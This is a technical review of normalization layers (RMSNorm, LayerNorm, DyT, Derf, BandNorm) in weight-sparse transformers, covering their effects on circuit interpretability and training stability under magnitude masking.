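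For someone who wants readable circuits, the choice hardly depends on whether the mean of the stream is close to zero. Subtracting a mean near zero accomplishes nothing, and subtracting a larger one shifts every empty channel away from zero. LayerNorm would be worth using only if centering made sparse training noticeably better, and the evidence from dense models gives little reason to expect that. Someone who already has a sparse model with LayerNorm can measure $\mu/\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ on real text. Where the ratio is small, replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm and folding the bias should change the model very little. When $x$ is at 85 degrees to the all-ones vector, the ratio is about 0.09 and the two scales differ by only 0.4%.

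### What the released code does

OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* is a standalone release of the model behind the bracket-counting and variable-tracking circuits. Its code supports both LayerNorm and RMSNorm, and the default is LayerNorm with a bias. Anyone who reuses the code for a new model and wants RMSNorm has to turn on a single setting, which switches the internal layers and the final one together. The RMSNorm layers apply their gain as a separate step, so an analyst who wants it folded into the weights has to do that afterwards.

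Gao and colleagues mostly trained without positional embeddings, but in some earlier experiments they attached them to the residual stream as extra channels that layers could read but not write to. The code gives these channels their own normalization layers, so a token's position cannot change the other channels' values through the normalization scale.

Drori's replication closely follows Gao and colleagues' training. Drori describes freezing "layernorm", but the configuration for a dense four-layer model trained on simple stories specifies RMSNorm. People often use "layernorm" for any normalization layer, so readers can check a model's settings to find out whether it subtracts the mean.

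### Reading activations before and after normalization

The pruning masks for read nodes sit immediately after each internal RMSNorm, so a read node's activation is relative to the size of the whole stream, while a write node's activation is in the stream's units. Suppose an early layer writes a 2 to some channel and no later layer changes it. A layer that reads the stream when its scale is 1 receives 2, but a later layer that reads it when the scale has grown to 5 receives 0.4. Someone who compares only the read nodes might conclude that the model was erasing the information. Gupta and colleagues point out that the stream's scale normally grows with depth.

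Activations before normalization are therefore the right ones for tracing which layer wrote what, because the layers' contributions add up there. Activations after normalization show what a layer receives. A zero after normalization can mean that the channel was empty or only that other channels were larger, because the released code records read nodes after selecting the largest quarter.

An edit, like pruning, changes the scale only if it is made before the division. The final normalization has no read nodes after it, because only the attention and MLP blocks have masks. The unembedding matrix therefore takes the whole normalized stream as input, regardless of what was pruned upstream.

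The difference in units caused a practical problem when Gao and colleagues used sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with bridges, which are maps between its residual stream and that of an existing dense model. The bridges act before normalization and learn to compensate for any difference in scale. But the nodes they wanted to edit come after normalization, where both models' activations have a root mean square of about 1, so that compensation is wrong there.

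The size of the correction follows from the two scales, $r_s$ in the sparse model and $r_d$ in the dense one:

1. Changing a read node in the sparse model by $\Delta$ corresponds to changing its stream by $r_s\Delta$, if the scale itself stays fixed.
2. The bridge turns this into a change of $r_s\Delta\,g$ in the dense stream, where $g$ is the row of the bridge for that channel.
3. The dense model's normalization divides by $r_d$, so the next layer receives a change of $(r_s/r_d)\,\Delta\,g$.

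Gao and colleagues multiply the bridge weights by a ratio of the two models' root mean squares, averaged over a reference dataset. If the root mean squares are typically 10 and 2, the factor is 5. On a token where the true ratio is 6, the edit is one-sixth too small.

They tested the method on a four-layer dense model. For a prompt with a double-quoted string, they computed how the activation of the sparse model's quote-type channel would differ if the string were single-quoted, then added the translated difference to the dense model at strengths from 0 to 1. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A second edit, meant to make a line with `return True` look like one with `while True`, raised the probability of a colon less steeply. Because they varied the strength, a constant error in the ratio would only stretch or compress these curves. Variation in the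 ratio from token to token would distort the edit, and a single average cannot correct for that.

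## Keeping training stable when few weights are nonzero

The argument for keeping RMSNorm in a sparse model, even though it links channels, is that it helps stabilize training. As magnitude masking removes weights, the sums that neurons compute get smaller, and RMSNorm restores the overall scale of each layer's input. It cannot even out differences between neurons, and Gao and colleagues use several other measures to keep training stable. Nobody seems to have trained a weight-sparse transformer both with and without normalization, so its importance in these models is only inferred.

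### How a neuron's input shrinks

Before applying its nonlinear function, a neuron computes a sum $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$ over its $k$ nonzero incoming weights. Suppose that the weights have mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2$, and that they are independent of each other and of the inputs. The square of the sum has $k$ terms of the form $w_i^2x_i^2$, and the remaining terms, such as $w_1w_2x_1x_2$, average to zero. That leaves

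$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = k\,\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]$$

Going from 2,048 incoming weights to 4 of the same typical size divides the variance by 512 and the standard deviation by about 23.

Magnitude masking does less damage because it keeps the largest weights. If the original weights follow a normal distribution, the largest 4 in 2,048 are about 3.4 times the typical size, so the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of 6.7. The same calculation for milder sparsity shows that most of the loss comes late:

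| Incoming weights kept, out of 2,048 | Shrinkage, random weights kept | Shrinkage, largest weights kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.4 times | 1.04 times |
| 205 | 3.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 20 | 10 times | 3.4 times |
| 4 | 23 times | 6.7 times |

These factors apply to a single masking step on untrained weights. In a real run, the remaining weights keep training, so they can grow to compensate and are no longer independent of the inputs.

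Dey, Bergsma and Hestness (2024) derived the same formula in *Sparse maximal update parameterization* and measured the effect in GPT-like transformers with random, fixed masks. With standard initialization and learning rates, the activations of the attention and MLP blocks became much smaller as sparsity increased. These models had LayerNorm, so normalizing a block's input evidently does not keep its activations from shrinking.

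### What RMSNorm restores

In a pre-norm transformer, RMSNorm rescales each layer's input to a root mean square of 1, apart from the learned gain. This keeps $\mathbb{E}[x^2]$ in the formula at 1, however masking has changed earlier layers. If the whole residual stream becomes ten times smaller, the scale $r$ does too, and the next layer reads the same vector as before.

Without normalization or residual connections, the shrinkage would multiply from layer to layer, and two layers with four random weights per neuron would reduce the signal 512-fold. Residual connections prevent the worst of this because they carry the token's embedding forward unchanged. RMSNorm also keeps the input scale steady as the size of the residual stream changes during training.

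RMSNorm also affects gradients. Its derivative contains a factor of $1/r$, so when the stream becomes half as large, the gradients that flow back through the layer double. The weights that write to the stream therefore get larger gradients when their output is small, which may help them recover. Gradients could also spike if $r$ falls quickly, which may be part of why these models need gradient clipping.

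### What a shared scale cannot fix

RMSNorm normalizes the input to a block, but the block then applies at least two weight matrices before its output reaches another normalization layer. Suppose that randomly masking all but four of a neuron's input weights in a dense model shrinks the standard deviation of the neuron's input from 1 to 0.044. GELU, the smooth nonlinear function these models use, turns 0.044 into 0.023 and −0.044 into −0.021, so the neuron is now almost linear. A later normalization layer can enlarge the neuron's output but cannot restore the nonlinearity.

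Attention has a similar problem. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so if both are about 23 times smaller, the score is 512 times smaller. Scores that ranged from −2 to 2 would then range from −0.004 to 0.004, and the head would attend almost equally to every token. With the largest weights kept, the range would be about −0.045 to 0.045. Attention would still be nearly uniform, so the weights would have to grow before the head could select particular tokens.

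Normalization divides the whole residual stream vector by one number, so it also preserves the relative sizes of the embeddings and the block outputs. If the block outputs shrink while the embeddings stay the same size, the embeddings dominate the normalized vector. Dey and colleagues suspect that this is why the best initial weight size jumped between sparsity levels under one of the schemes they tested. The imbalance may be smaller in Gao and colleagues' models because they mask the embeddings too, while Dey and colleagues kept them dense.

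RMSNorm also does not compensate for differences in $k$ between neurons. One neuron may keep 4 incoming weights while another in the same matrix keeps 64. If the weights are of equal size, the second neuron's pre-activation has four times the standard deviation of the first's. Dividing their shared input by $r$ does not change that ratio. The learned gain does not change it either, because it is set per channel rather than per neuron.

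Differences in $k$ are not necessarily a fault, however. In some early experiments, Gao and colleagues selected the largest weights with an approximate method that divides a matrix into buckets. Training got worse because the buckets lined up with the matrix's rows. This would tend to give each row a similar number of nonzero weights, so the result suggests that models benefit from distributing nonzero weights unevenly across rows.

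At the extreme, a neuron loses all its connections and dies. Zero weights in these models normally still receive gradients and can return, but suppose that a neuron's incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias are all zero:

1. The neuron's input is 0 and GELU of 0 is 0, so its output is 0 on every token.
2. The gradient of an outgoing weight is proportional to the neuron's output, so it is 0.
3. The gradient of an incoming weight flows back through the outgoing weights, so it is also 0.

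Once the optimizer's running averages have decayed, further training can't revive a dead neuron, however its input is scaled. Gao and colleagues report many dead neurons even with RMSNorm and a minimum number of nonzero weights per neuron, and they hope better ways of reinitializing neurons will help.

Korznikov and colleagues also had dead neurons in their activation-sparse model, even with RMSNorm. Every 1,000 steps, they reinitialized any neuron that was active on fewer than 5 in a million tokens. Few neurons were dead when the MLP layers had up to 16 times as many neurons as the residual stream had channels, but the fraction rose in wider layers that allowed only a few active neurons per token. The cause was competition between neurons for a place among the active ones, rather than missing weights.

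### The other stabilizers

Gao and colleagues combined RMSNorm with a set of training measures and tested most of them by changing one at a time. They swept the learning rate for every experiment. Without a sweep, a change can look harmful only because it needs a different learning rate.

| Measure | Setting | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient clipping | Root mean square at most 1 | Essential for stability |
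| Learning-rate warmup | First 1% of training | Critical at higher learning rates; a longer warmup helps slightly |
| Learning-rate factor | $1/\sqrt{L_0}$ | Necessary for any benefit from lowering L0 gradually |
| Gradual lowering of L0 | First 50% of training, or 80% for the largest, sparsest models | Helps substantially, though much faster schedules can reach a similar loss |
| Minimum number of weights | 4 per neuron or attention channel | Fewer dead neurons intended; hurts the loss |
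| Adam's $\epsilon$ | 0.1 | Swept, with no stated verdict |

Clipping divides the whole gradient by its root mean square whenever that exceeds 1, which shrinks the gradient but keeps its direction. This is a much looser limit than the more familiar clipping of the gradient's norm to 1, since a gradient with 100 million entries and a root mean square of 1 has a norm of 10,000.

Warmup raises the learning rate from near zero at the start of training. Pre-norm reduces the need for warmup in dense models, but weight-sparse models with pre-norm still need it at higher learning rates. Warmup substantially improved the best loss Gao and colleagues could reach.

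The factor of $1/\sqrt{L_0}$ compensates for sparsity by making each update larger. In a model that ends with 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero, it raises the learning rate 32-fold over the annealing period, on top of the usual warmup and decay. Because L0 falls linearly, most of that increase comes near the end of annealing. The factor is 1.4 after a quarter of training and 3.2 after 45%, then rises another tenfold over the next 5%. Gao and colleagues call this schedule "sharkfin" because of the shape of the resulting curve.

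The evidence for lowering L0 gradually is mixed. Gao and colleagues write that spreading the change over much of training helps optimization substantially, but also that schedules which remove most weights within the first few steps have reached similar final loss. They also found a bug that made the embeddings, unembedding and biases sparse within a few steps in the middle of training, while the other weights followed the planned schedule. Fixing the bug made the models very slightly worse, so they left it in. Training evidently tolerates some abrupt changes. RMSNorm may be part of the reason, because it immediately rescales the residual stream when the embeddings suddenly lose most of their entries, but the experiment does not separate its effect from that of clipping.

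Requiring at least four nonzero weights per neuron keeps neurons connected but doesn't guarantee them an input on every token. Each layer reads only the largest quarter of its channels, so if each of a neuron's four channels independently had a one-in-four chance of passing, all four would be blocked on about 32% of tokens. Gao and colleagues are unsure whether they would use the minimum again. Its effect on interpretability is unclear, and it may keep irrelevant neurons that training would otherwise discard, making a random sample of neurons look less interpretable.

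Adam, the optimizer, divides each weight's average gradient by its typical magnitude plus a small constant $\epsilon$. For a weight with a steady gradient $g$, the update is about

$$\eta\,\frac{g}{|g|+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With the usual $\epsilon$ of around $10^{-8}$, gradients of 1 and 0.001 produce almost the same update. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first produces 91% of $\eta$ and the second only 1%. This probably suits magnitude masking, because a weight at zero can return only if one update makes it large enough to survive, and a large $\epsilon$ reserves such jumps for weights with substantial gradients. It also makes the updates depend on the size of the gradients, which normalization affects through the factor $1/r$. Anyone who removes RMSNorm should therefore expect to retune $\epsilon$ and the learning rate.

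Magnitude masking is more stable than at least one alternative. On a toy language-modeling task, Gao and colleagues compared it with a method that learns which weights to keep, using a smooth penalty on how many it keeps. Under a strong penalty, the model often switched off all its weights and stopped learning, so they set a minimum for the penalty. Even then, the loss was slightly higher than with magnitude masking at every sparsity level.

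### The missing ablation

Gao and colleagues plot 18 ablations of the training setup in their appendix. The ablations cover warmup, learning-rate decay, clipping, the L0 schedule, attention heads, biases, positional embeddings, the bigram table and Adam's settings, but none removes RMSNorm or replaces it with LayerNorm. The reasons they give for choosing RMSNorm concern interpretability, not stability.

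Later work with weight-sparse transformers does not fill the gap. Drori's replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, changed normalization only while pruning, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not train their own sparse models.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) comes closest to changing the normalization. Sheng and Fu trained eight-layer models, with 0% to 90% of the weights at zero, to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The supervised models used RMSNorm. For reinforcement learning, Sheng and Fu loaded the same weights into models with LayerNorm and set the new biases to zero.

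Averaged over five sparsity levels, the best-prepared models' accuracy on proofs that combine several rules rose after the switch from 44% to 68% in one group and from 47% to 78% in another, so the switch did not prevent further learning. But Sheng and Fu compare only the endpoints, and reinforcement learning could have repaired any damage or hidden a benefit. LayerNorm also supplies the same kind of shared scale as RMSNorm, so the switch cannot show what happens without a shared scale. At 90% sparsity, a neuron still has about 205 of 2,048 possible incoming weights, and the shrinkage is far milder than with four.

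The claim that weight-sparse transformers need normalization therefore rests on the variance calculation, experience with dense models, and the fact that all the successful sparse models use it. These are good reasons to keep normalization by default, but they do not show how much worse training would be without it. A fair test would train sparse and dense models with and without RMSNorm, retuning the learning rate, clipping and $\epsilon$ for each. The dense models are needed because removing normalization could hurt them just as much, in which case sparsity would not be the cause.

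### Scaling rules as a partial substitute

If masking shrinks activations by a predictable amount, researchers can compensate for it directly. Dey and colleagues developed SµPar to do this, extending a method for dense models called maximal update parameterization (µP). µP sets initial weights and learning rates so that activations, gradients and the effect of each update stay about the same size as a model gets wider, which lets researchers tune a small model and reuse the settings in a large one. SµPar does the same when the fraction of nonzero weights, $\rho$, changes.

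At a given width, relative to a dense model, SµPar makes two changes:

$$\sigma_w^2 \rightarrow \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\rho}, \qquad \eta \rightarrow \frac{\eta}{\rho}$$

Raising the initial variance of the weights offsets the smaller $k$ in the variance formula. The learning rate needs a larger correction than the initial weights do. Contributions from random weights partly cancel, so their sum grows with $\sqrt{k}$, but Adam's updates to a neuron's weights tend to push its output in the same direction, so their combined effect grows with $k$. Going from 2,048 nonzero weights per neuron to 4 therefore calls for initial weights about 23 times as large and a learning rate 512 times as high.

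Dey and colleagues tested SµPar with random masks that stay fixed throughout training. Its best learning rate stayed near $2^{-6}$ at every sparsity level they tried, while the best rate for µP and the standard settings changed with sparsity. In models with 610 million parameters and 99.2% of the weights at zero, SµPar gave 11.9% lower loss than the standard settings and 1.9% lower loss than µP. Most of the 11.9% gain seems to come from better tuning. In another experiment, which used the best learning rate for each method at each sparsity level, SµPar's average advantage was 0.8% over the standard settings and 2.1% over µP.

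Another of their experiments confirms that $k$ is the quantity to track when setting the learning rate. When they widened models and increased sparsity together, keeping the number of nonzero weights per neuron fixed, the best learning rate under the standard settings hardly moved. In the models of Gao and colleagues, doubling the width at a fixed L0 roughly halves the number of nonzero weights per neuron. Their factor of $1/\sqrt{L_0}$ stays the same, so any adjustment for this change has to be found through the learning rate sweep.

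Magnitude masking breaks the assumptions behind SµPar. Dey and colleagues tested SµPar with gradual magnitude pruning, which updates the mask every 100 steps and is close to the method used for weight-sparse transformers. Sparser models still needed higher learning rates under the standard settings but lower ones under SµPar, so SµPar had overcorrected. This happens because the largest weights preserve more of the signal than randomly chosen ones, which also explains the table of shrinkage factors.

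The best learning-rate correction for magnitude masking thus seems to lie between none and $1/\rho$. The factor Gao and colleagues chose falls in that range. When 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, it raises the learning rate 32-fold, while SµPar would raise it 1,000-fold. The agreement is only rough, because the derivation of SµPar for Adam leaves out $\epsilon$, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 changes how updates scale.

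Later work on dense models raises doubts about how long any such rule stays accurate. According to *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), the assumptions of µP hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay, which steadily pulls weights toward zero, keeps the updates stable across widths, and µP mostly acts like extra warmup. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) traces most of µP's advantage to the embeddings and finds that training becomes unstable if the embedding learning rate is too low. Since Gao and colleagues already use warmup and a weight decay of 0.1, a scaling rule might add less to their setup than it did in the experiments on SµPar.

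*Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) derives training rules for mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameter blocks (experts) for each token. Under these rules, training behaves consistently as long as the fraction of active experts stays fixed. The weights within each expert are dense, so the rules do not address neurons with only a few inputs.

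Scaling rules have one advantage over normalization for reading circuits, which is that the constants they set can be folded into the weights without making any zero weight nonzero or linking any channels. A rule could give each neuron its own factor of $1/\sqrt{k}$, which would correct the differences between neurons that RMSNorm leaves in place. Some earlier work on sparse networks initialized neurons this way, but under magnitude masking $k$ changes during training, so the factor would have to change with it.

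But a constant scales every token's vector by the same factor. If one vector is five times as large as another, RMSNorm rescales both to the same size before the next layer, while a constant preserves the difference. Normalization also adjusts at every step to changes that a scaling rule doesn't account for. The models that Dey and colleagues trained kept LayerNorm, so their results support using a scaling rule alongside normalization. No one has tested whether such a rule could help a weight-sparse transformer train without normalization.

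## Training without normalization from the start

The evidence on training without normalization comes from dense models. To make circuits readable, a replacement for normalization has to let the model train and stop channels from affecting each other through a shared scale. Dynamic Tanh and Derf, the best-known replacements, do both in dense language models, but they apply a nonlinear function to each channel that can't be folded into a weight matrix. They are also more sensitive than LayerNorm to changes in weight size, which magnitude masking causes throughout training.

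### Leaving the layers out

The simplest option is to leave out normalization layers without replacing them. Nabeshima did this in TinyModel. Its page on the Python Package Index (PyPI) describes it as a four-layer model with 44 million parameters, trained on simple stories for interpretability research. Each layer and the unembedding read the residual stream directly, so there is no normalization scale to freeze or fold, and no hidden link between channels.

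The code in Nabeshima's *tinymodel* repository initializes the embeddings with a standard deviation of 0.0001. At the start of training, the queries and keys in the first block are therefore tiny, attention is almost uniform, and predictions hardly depend on the text. This may partly explain why early training is manageable. TinyModel has no counterpart with LayerNorm for comparison, so it shows that training without normalization can work at this size but not what is lost by leaving normalization out. Heimersheim's post *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* says that training larger models this way is very hard or impossible, partly based on hearsay that it needs a low learning rate.

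Experiments on image models support that caution. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced every normalization layer of a vision transformer with multiplication by a learned constant. This amounts to fixed-scale normalization from the first step, and it would suit circuit analysis well because the constant can be folded into the adjacent weights. Training diverged at both model sizes they tried. The larger model reached at most 61.0% accuracy, compared with 82.3% with LayerNorm.

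Controlling the weights instead of the activations worked better in some cases. Fixup and SkipInit, which only adjust the initial weights, reached 77.2% and 74.1% in the same model and needed much lower learning rates. σReparam reached 82.5%. Throughout training, it controls the spectral norm of the weight matrices, which is the most a matrix can stretch any vector. This little-known method might be useful to interpretability researchers because only ordinary matrices remain after training, and if the constraint rescales a whole matrix at once, the zero weights stay at zero. However, Zhu and colleagues compared these methods only on images.

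### Dynamic Tanh and Derf

Zhu and colleagues' own proposal, Dynamic Tanh (DyT), replaces each normalization layer with

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)_i = \gamma_i \tanh(\alpha x_i) + \beta_i$$

where $\alpha$ is one learned number per layer, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the usual gain and bias. They got the idea from plotting the outputs of LayerNorm against its inputs in trained networks. For any one token the points lie on a straight line, but the slope differs between tokens, and in deeper layers the lines together form an S-shaped curve.

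One can also reach such a curve from the formula for RMSNorm, by separating channel $i$ from the rest:

$$y_i = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,x_i}{\sqrt{x_i^2 + \sum_{k\neq i} x_k^2}}$$

The other channels affect channel $i$ only through the sum over them. Replacing that sum with a constant leaves an S-shaped function of $x_i$ alone. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives one such function, DyISRU, by decoupling the channels, and finds that it matches normalization more closely than DyT does on outliers.

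Because DyT handles each channel separately, its derivative has no cross-channel term:

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = \gamma_i\,\alpha\,\bigl(1-\tanh^2(\alpha x_i)\bigr)\,\delta_{ij}$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the vector (2, 4, 4, 8) becomes (0.38, 0.66, 0.66, 0.92). Deleting the fourth channel leaves the other three outputs unchanged. In the models of Gao and colleagues, the only remaining link between channels would be the selection of the largest quarter of the values.

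The curve also has a drawback, which is that equal writes to a channel can have unequal effects. If two layers each write a 4 to the same channel, the first contributes 0.66 to what the next layer reads, and the second adds only another 0.26. A circuit diagram therefore needs a curve at every read node, although a function of one input is at least easy to plot. In a circuit like the one that counts open brackets, a deeper list would still give a larger reading, so a threshold could still work, but the readings for the deepest levels would be close together near the top of the curve.

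Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens without normalization layers. The final training loss was 0.01 higher than with RMSNorm at 7 and 13 billion parameters and the same at 34 and 70 billion. Models with and without RMSNorm had the same average score on 15 benchmark tasks at every size. These results required adding a learned scalar after the embeddings and searching for the best initial $\alpha$ in shorter runs. The best value depended mainly on model width. At 2,048 channels it was 1.0 before attention and 0.5 elsewhere, and at 8,192 channels it was 0.2 before attention and 0.05 elsewhere.

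Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, searched for a better curve. They found that a replacement should be roughly centered on zero, bounded, responsive near zero, and always increasing or always decreasing. Unbounded curves can work too if they grow slowly enough, but a straight line failed to train. The winner was Derf:

$$\mathrm{Derf}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x_i + s) + \beta_i, \qquad \mathrm{erf}(u) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int_0^u e^{-t^2}\,dt$$

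A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on the OpenWebText collection of web pages, reached a validation loss of 2.94 with either Derf or LayerNorm and 2.97 with DyT. Chen and colleagues tuned the initial $\alpha$ for both Derf and DyT. Derf's advantages were larger on images, where it beat LayerNorm.

The learned shift $s$ is a drawback in a sparse model because an empty channel comes out as $\gamma_i\,\mathrm{erf}(s) + \beta_i$ instead of zero. This value is the same for every token, so a bias can absorb it, unlike the shift LayerNorm causes. However, it could still interfere with selecting the largest quarter of the channels. Removing $s$ lowered accuracy on images only from 82.8% to 82.6%, so setting both $s$ and $\beta$ to zero would be a sensible default when using Derf under magnitude masking.

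In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) took advantage of DyT's lack of cross-channel terms to study sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a small number of active features. One type of autoencoder in the study trains on the derivatives of later features with respect to earlier ones. These derivatives take a lot of computation with LayerNorm, so they switched to DyT to keep the calculation tractable. However, their model had only 216,000 parameters, and they introduced DyT by fine-tuning rather than training with it from the start.

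Converting a trained model may be easier than training without normalization from the start. *LENS* (2026) replaces both LayerNorm and the softmax in attention with learned functions. A 14-million-parameter language model trained this way from random weights did worse than the standard design on all three text datasets tested. Starting from a trained model's weights helped substantially. Since the softmax was also replaced, removing LayerNorm may not be the cause of the worse results. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) starts training with ordinary normalization and gradually replaces it with a fixed map.

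### When removing LayerNorm helps or hurts

The LLaMA results come from large models with tuned settings. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) tested DyT in smaller, shorter runs and found that it greatly lowered validation loss in some settings and greatly raised it in others. Verma trained GPT-2-style models of five sizes on 1 to 118 million tokens of Wikipedia text, with 5,000 steps and three random seeds per setting. The table gives the change in validation loss when DyT replaces LayerNorm, so negative numbers favor DyT.

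| Parameters | 1M tokens | 10M tokens | 118M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64M | −27.3% | +5.9% | +18.8% |
| 124M | −9.6% | −12.3% | +12.8% |
| 354M | +4.3% | −24.1% | +13.4% |
| 1.3B | +2.1% | −1.8% | +10.4% |
| 3.78B | +1.7% | not run | +27.9% |

The large gain in the first row reflects overfitting by the LayerNorm model. In 5,000 steps, the 64-million-parameter model goes through its million training tokens more than 160 times. With LayerNorm it memorized them, reaching a training loss of 0.12 and a validation loss of 9.38. With DyT the training loss stayed at 2.47 and the validation loss was 6.82. Verma attributes this difference to saturation, which limits what the model can store. About half of the values entering the DyT layers fell on the flat parts of the curve, compared with 23% when the model was trained on 118 million tokens.

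Three further experiments support this explanation. Replacing the tanh with a hard clip also helped at 1 million tokens and hurt at 118 million. At 118 million tokens, raising the initial $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 3 reduced the penalty from 42% to 15.5%. Heavy dropout, which randomly switches off half of the activations during training, made the LayerNorm model about as bad as the DyT model.

The last column matters most for weight-sparse models. They have few nonzero weights to memorize anything with, so protection from overfitting probably helps them little. But Verma's penalty comes partly from slow learning, since doubling the run to 10,000 steps reduced it from 18.8% to 10.6% for the smallest model.

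Text per parameter does not fully explain the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues. Their 70-billion-parameter model was trained on 2.9 tokens per parameter and matched RMSNorm, while Verma's smallest model was trained on 1.8 and did much worse than RMSNorm. Run length and tuning also differed, and at the smallest size no $\alpha$ that Verma tried closed the gap at 118 million tokens. DyT will therefore probably do worse than RMSNorm at first in a small sparse model, and a short run may not show the final result.

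Verma also saw training fail outright in 2 of 6 runs with a LLaMA-style architecture. The failures went away when GELU replaced the gating function in the MLP layers. Gao and colleagues' models already use GELU, so this failure may not affect them.

### BandNorm

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, wanted a model whose circuits an automated solver could check. Solvers handle straight-line pieces and comparisons well but struggle with the square root and division in LayerNorm. Somani's replacement, Signed L1 BandNorm, avoids both:

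1. Subtract the mean across channels.
2. Separate the positive values from the negative ones.
3. Adjust each group so that its total size stays within limits, with a projection if the total is too large and a bounded lift if it is too small.
4. Recombine the groups, subtract the mean again, and apply a learned gain and bias.

The mean and the two totals depend on all the channels, so BandNorm does not remove the link. A small example shows that it can even make the link stronger. The usual projection subtracts the same amount from every value in a group, stopping at zero, until the total fits. Suppose the limit is 2 per group, and leave out the gain and bias:

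| Layer | Output for (2, 4, 4, 8) | Output after deleting the fourth channel |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | (0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1.6) | (0.67, 1.33, 1.33, 0) |
| DyT, $\alpha = 0.2$ | (0.38, 0.66, 0.66, 0.92) | (0.38, 0.66, 0.66, 0) |
| BandNorm, limit 2 | (−2, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 1, 1, −2) |

Under BandNorm, deleting the fourth channel sets the first channel's output to zero and makes the second and third nonzero. The deleted channel's output is −2 because subtracting the mean shifts even channels that are zero, as it does in LayerNorm.

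BandNorm also raises the loss. At GPT-2 scale on OpenWebText, Somani's baseline with LayerNorm reached a loss of 3.134 and the version with BandNorm reached 3.318, an increase of 0.184, or about 20% higher perplexity. BandNorm was still the best of the replacements that Somani trained from scratch. Bounded clamps on each channel kept training stable but lost too much of the range of values, and unbounded ones let the residual stream grow. The replacements Somani lists do not include DyT or Derf, whose curves are not piecewise linear, so this result does not show that BandNorm is better than either. Chen and colleagues found gaps of 0.03 for DyT and zero for Derf at the same model size and on the same kind of text, which suggests that both do better than BandNorm, though the baselines differ. Somani now recommends removing LayerNorm after training, which added only 0.0087 to the loss.

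### How gradients grow at initialization

Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, offers a reason why elementwise replacements need more careful tuning. The theory concerns networks with random weights and asks how much gradients grow on their way back from the last layer to the first. In a simplified version, each MLP layer multiplies the average squared gradient by

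$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\,\hat{q}$$

where $\sigma$ measures the size of the layer's weights and $\hat{q}$ is the mean squared slope of the normalization layer or its replacement. Let $q$ be the mean square of the residual stream, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks $b$ in either design.

LayerNorm divides every channel by about $\sqrt{q}$, so $\hat{q} = 1/q$. With a tanh-like curve, channels near zero keep their full slope while the others have almost none. The fraction of channels near zero shrinks like $1/\sqrt{q}$, so $\hat{q}$ does too. With LayerNorm, block $b$ contributes a term that scales like $1/b$. These terms sum to a logarithm over many blocks, so gradients grow as a power of depth. With the tanh-like curve, the terms scale like $1/\sqrt{b}$, so gradients grow as $e^{\sqrt{b/\lambda}}$, which is eventually faster than any power.

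The exponent $\sqrt{b/\lambda}$ depends on the size of the weights through $\lambda$. If every weight matrix in the MLP layers and in the value and output steps of attention doubles, this exponent becomes four times as large. But the power for LayerNorm stays the same, because it depends only on the size of the MLP weights relative to the attention weights.

Alekseev tested the predictions on vision transformers. Models with Derf trained more slowly as depth increased, until they failed to converge, while LayerNorm models learned at about the same rate at every depth. In 12-block models, larger initial weights made Derf unstable, especially with a large $\alpha$, but LayerNorm stayed stable with weights up to four times the usual size. A lower learning rate, a longer warmup or a smaller $\alpha$ helped Derf, although an $\alpha$ of 0.1 slowed learning considerably. These were short, single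 runs on small images, so they reveal large instabilities better than small differences in quality. Gao and colleagues' models are fairly shallow, with eight blocks, which should make them easier to train with Derf.

### What magnitude masking would put to the test

These replacements are sensitive to weight size, which keeps changing under magnitude masking. If masking shrinks the residual stream to a tenth of its size, RMSNorm corrects this immediately, but a tanh in its nearly linear middle range passes on the smaller signal until $\alpha$ has grown tenfold. If the surviving weights later grow back, that $\alpha$ may be too large and push many channels onto the flat parts of the curve.

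In dense image models, Zhu and colleagues found that $\alpha$ stays nearly proportional to one over the standard deviation of the layer's inputs throughout training, so it might adjust fast enough if L0 declines slowly. An abrupt change would be harder to adjust to, such as the bug that made Gao and colleagues' embeddings sparse within a few steps. Logging $\alpha$, the spread of the inputs and the fraction of saturated values in every layer as L0 falls would show whether $\alpha$ adjusts fast enough.

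The learning rate could be a bigger problem. A lower rate stabilized Derf in Alekseev's experiments, whereas Gao and colleagues' schedule raises the rate as the model becomes sparser. A DyT or Derf model may therefore need a gentler schedule.

Alekseev's formulas do not apply directly, because they assume wide layers in which each neuron sums many random inputs. A neuron with four incoming weights chosen for their size violates that assumption. Measuring how gradients grow through the masked network at several points during training would be more reliable than adapting the theory.

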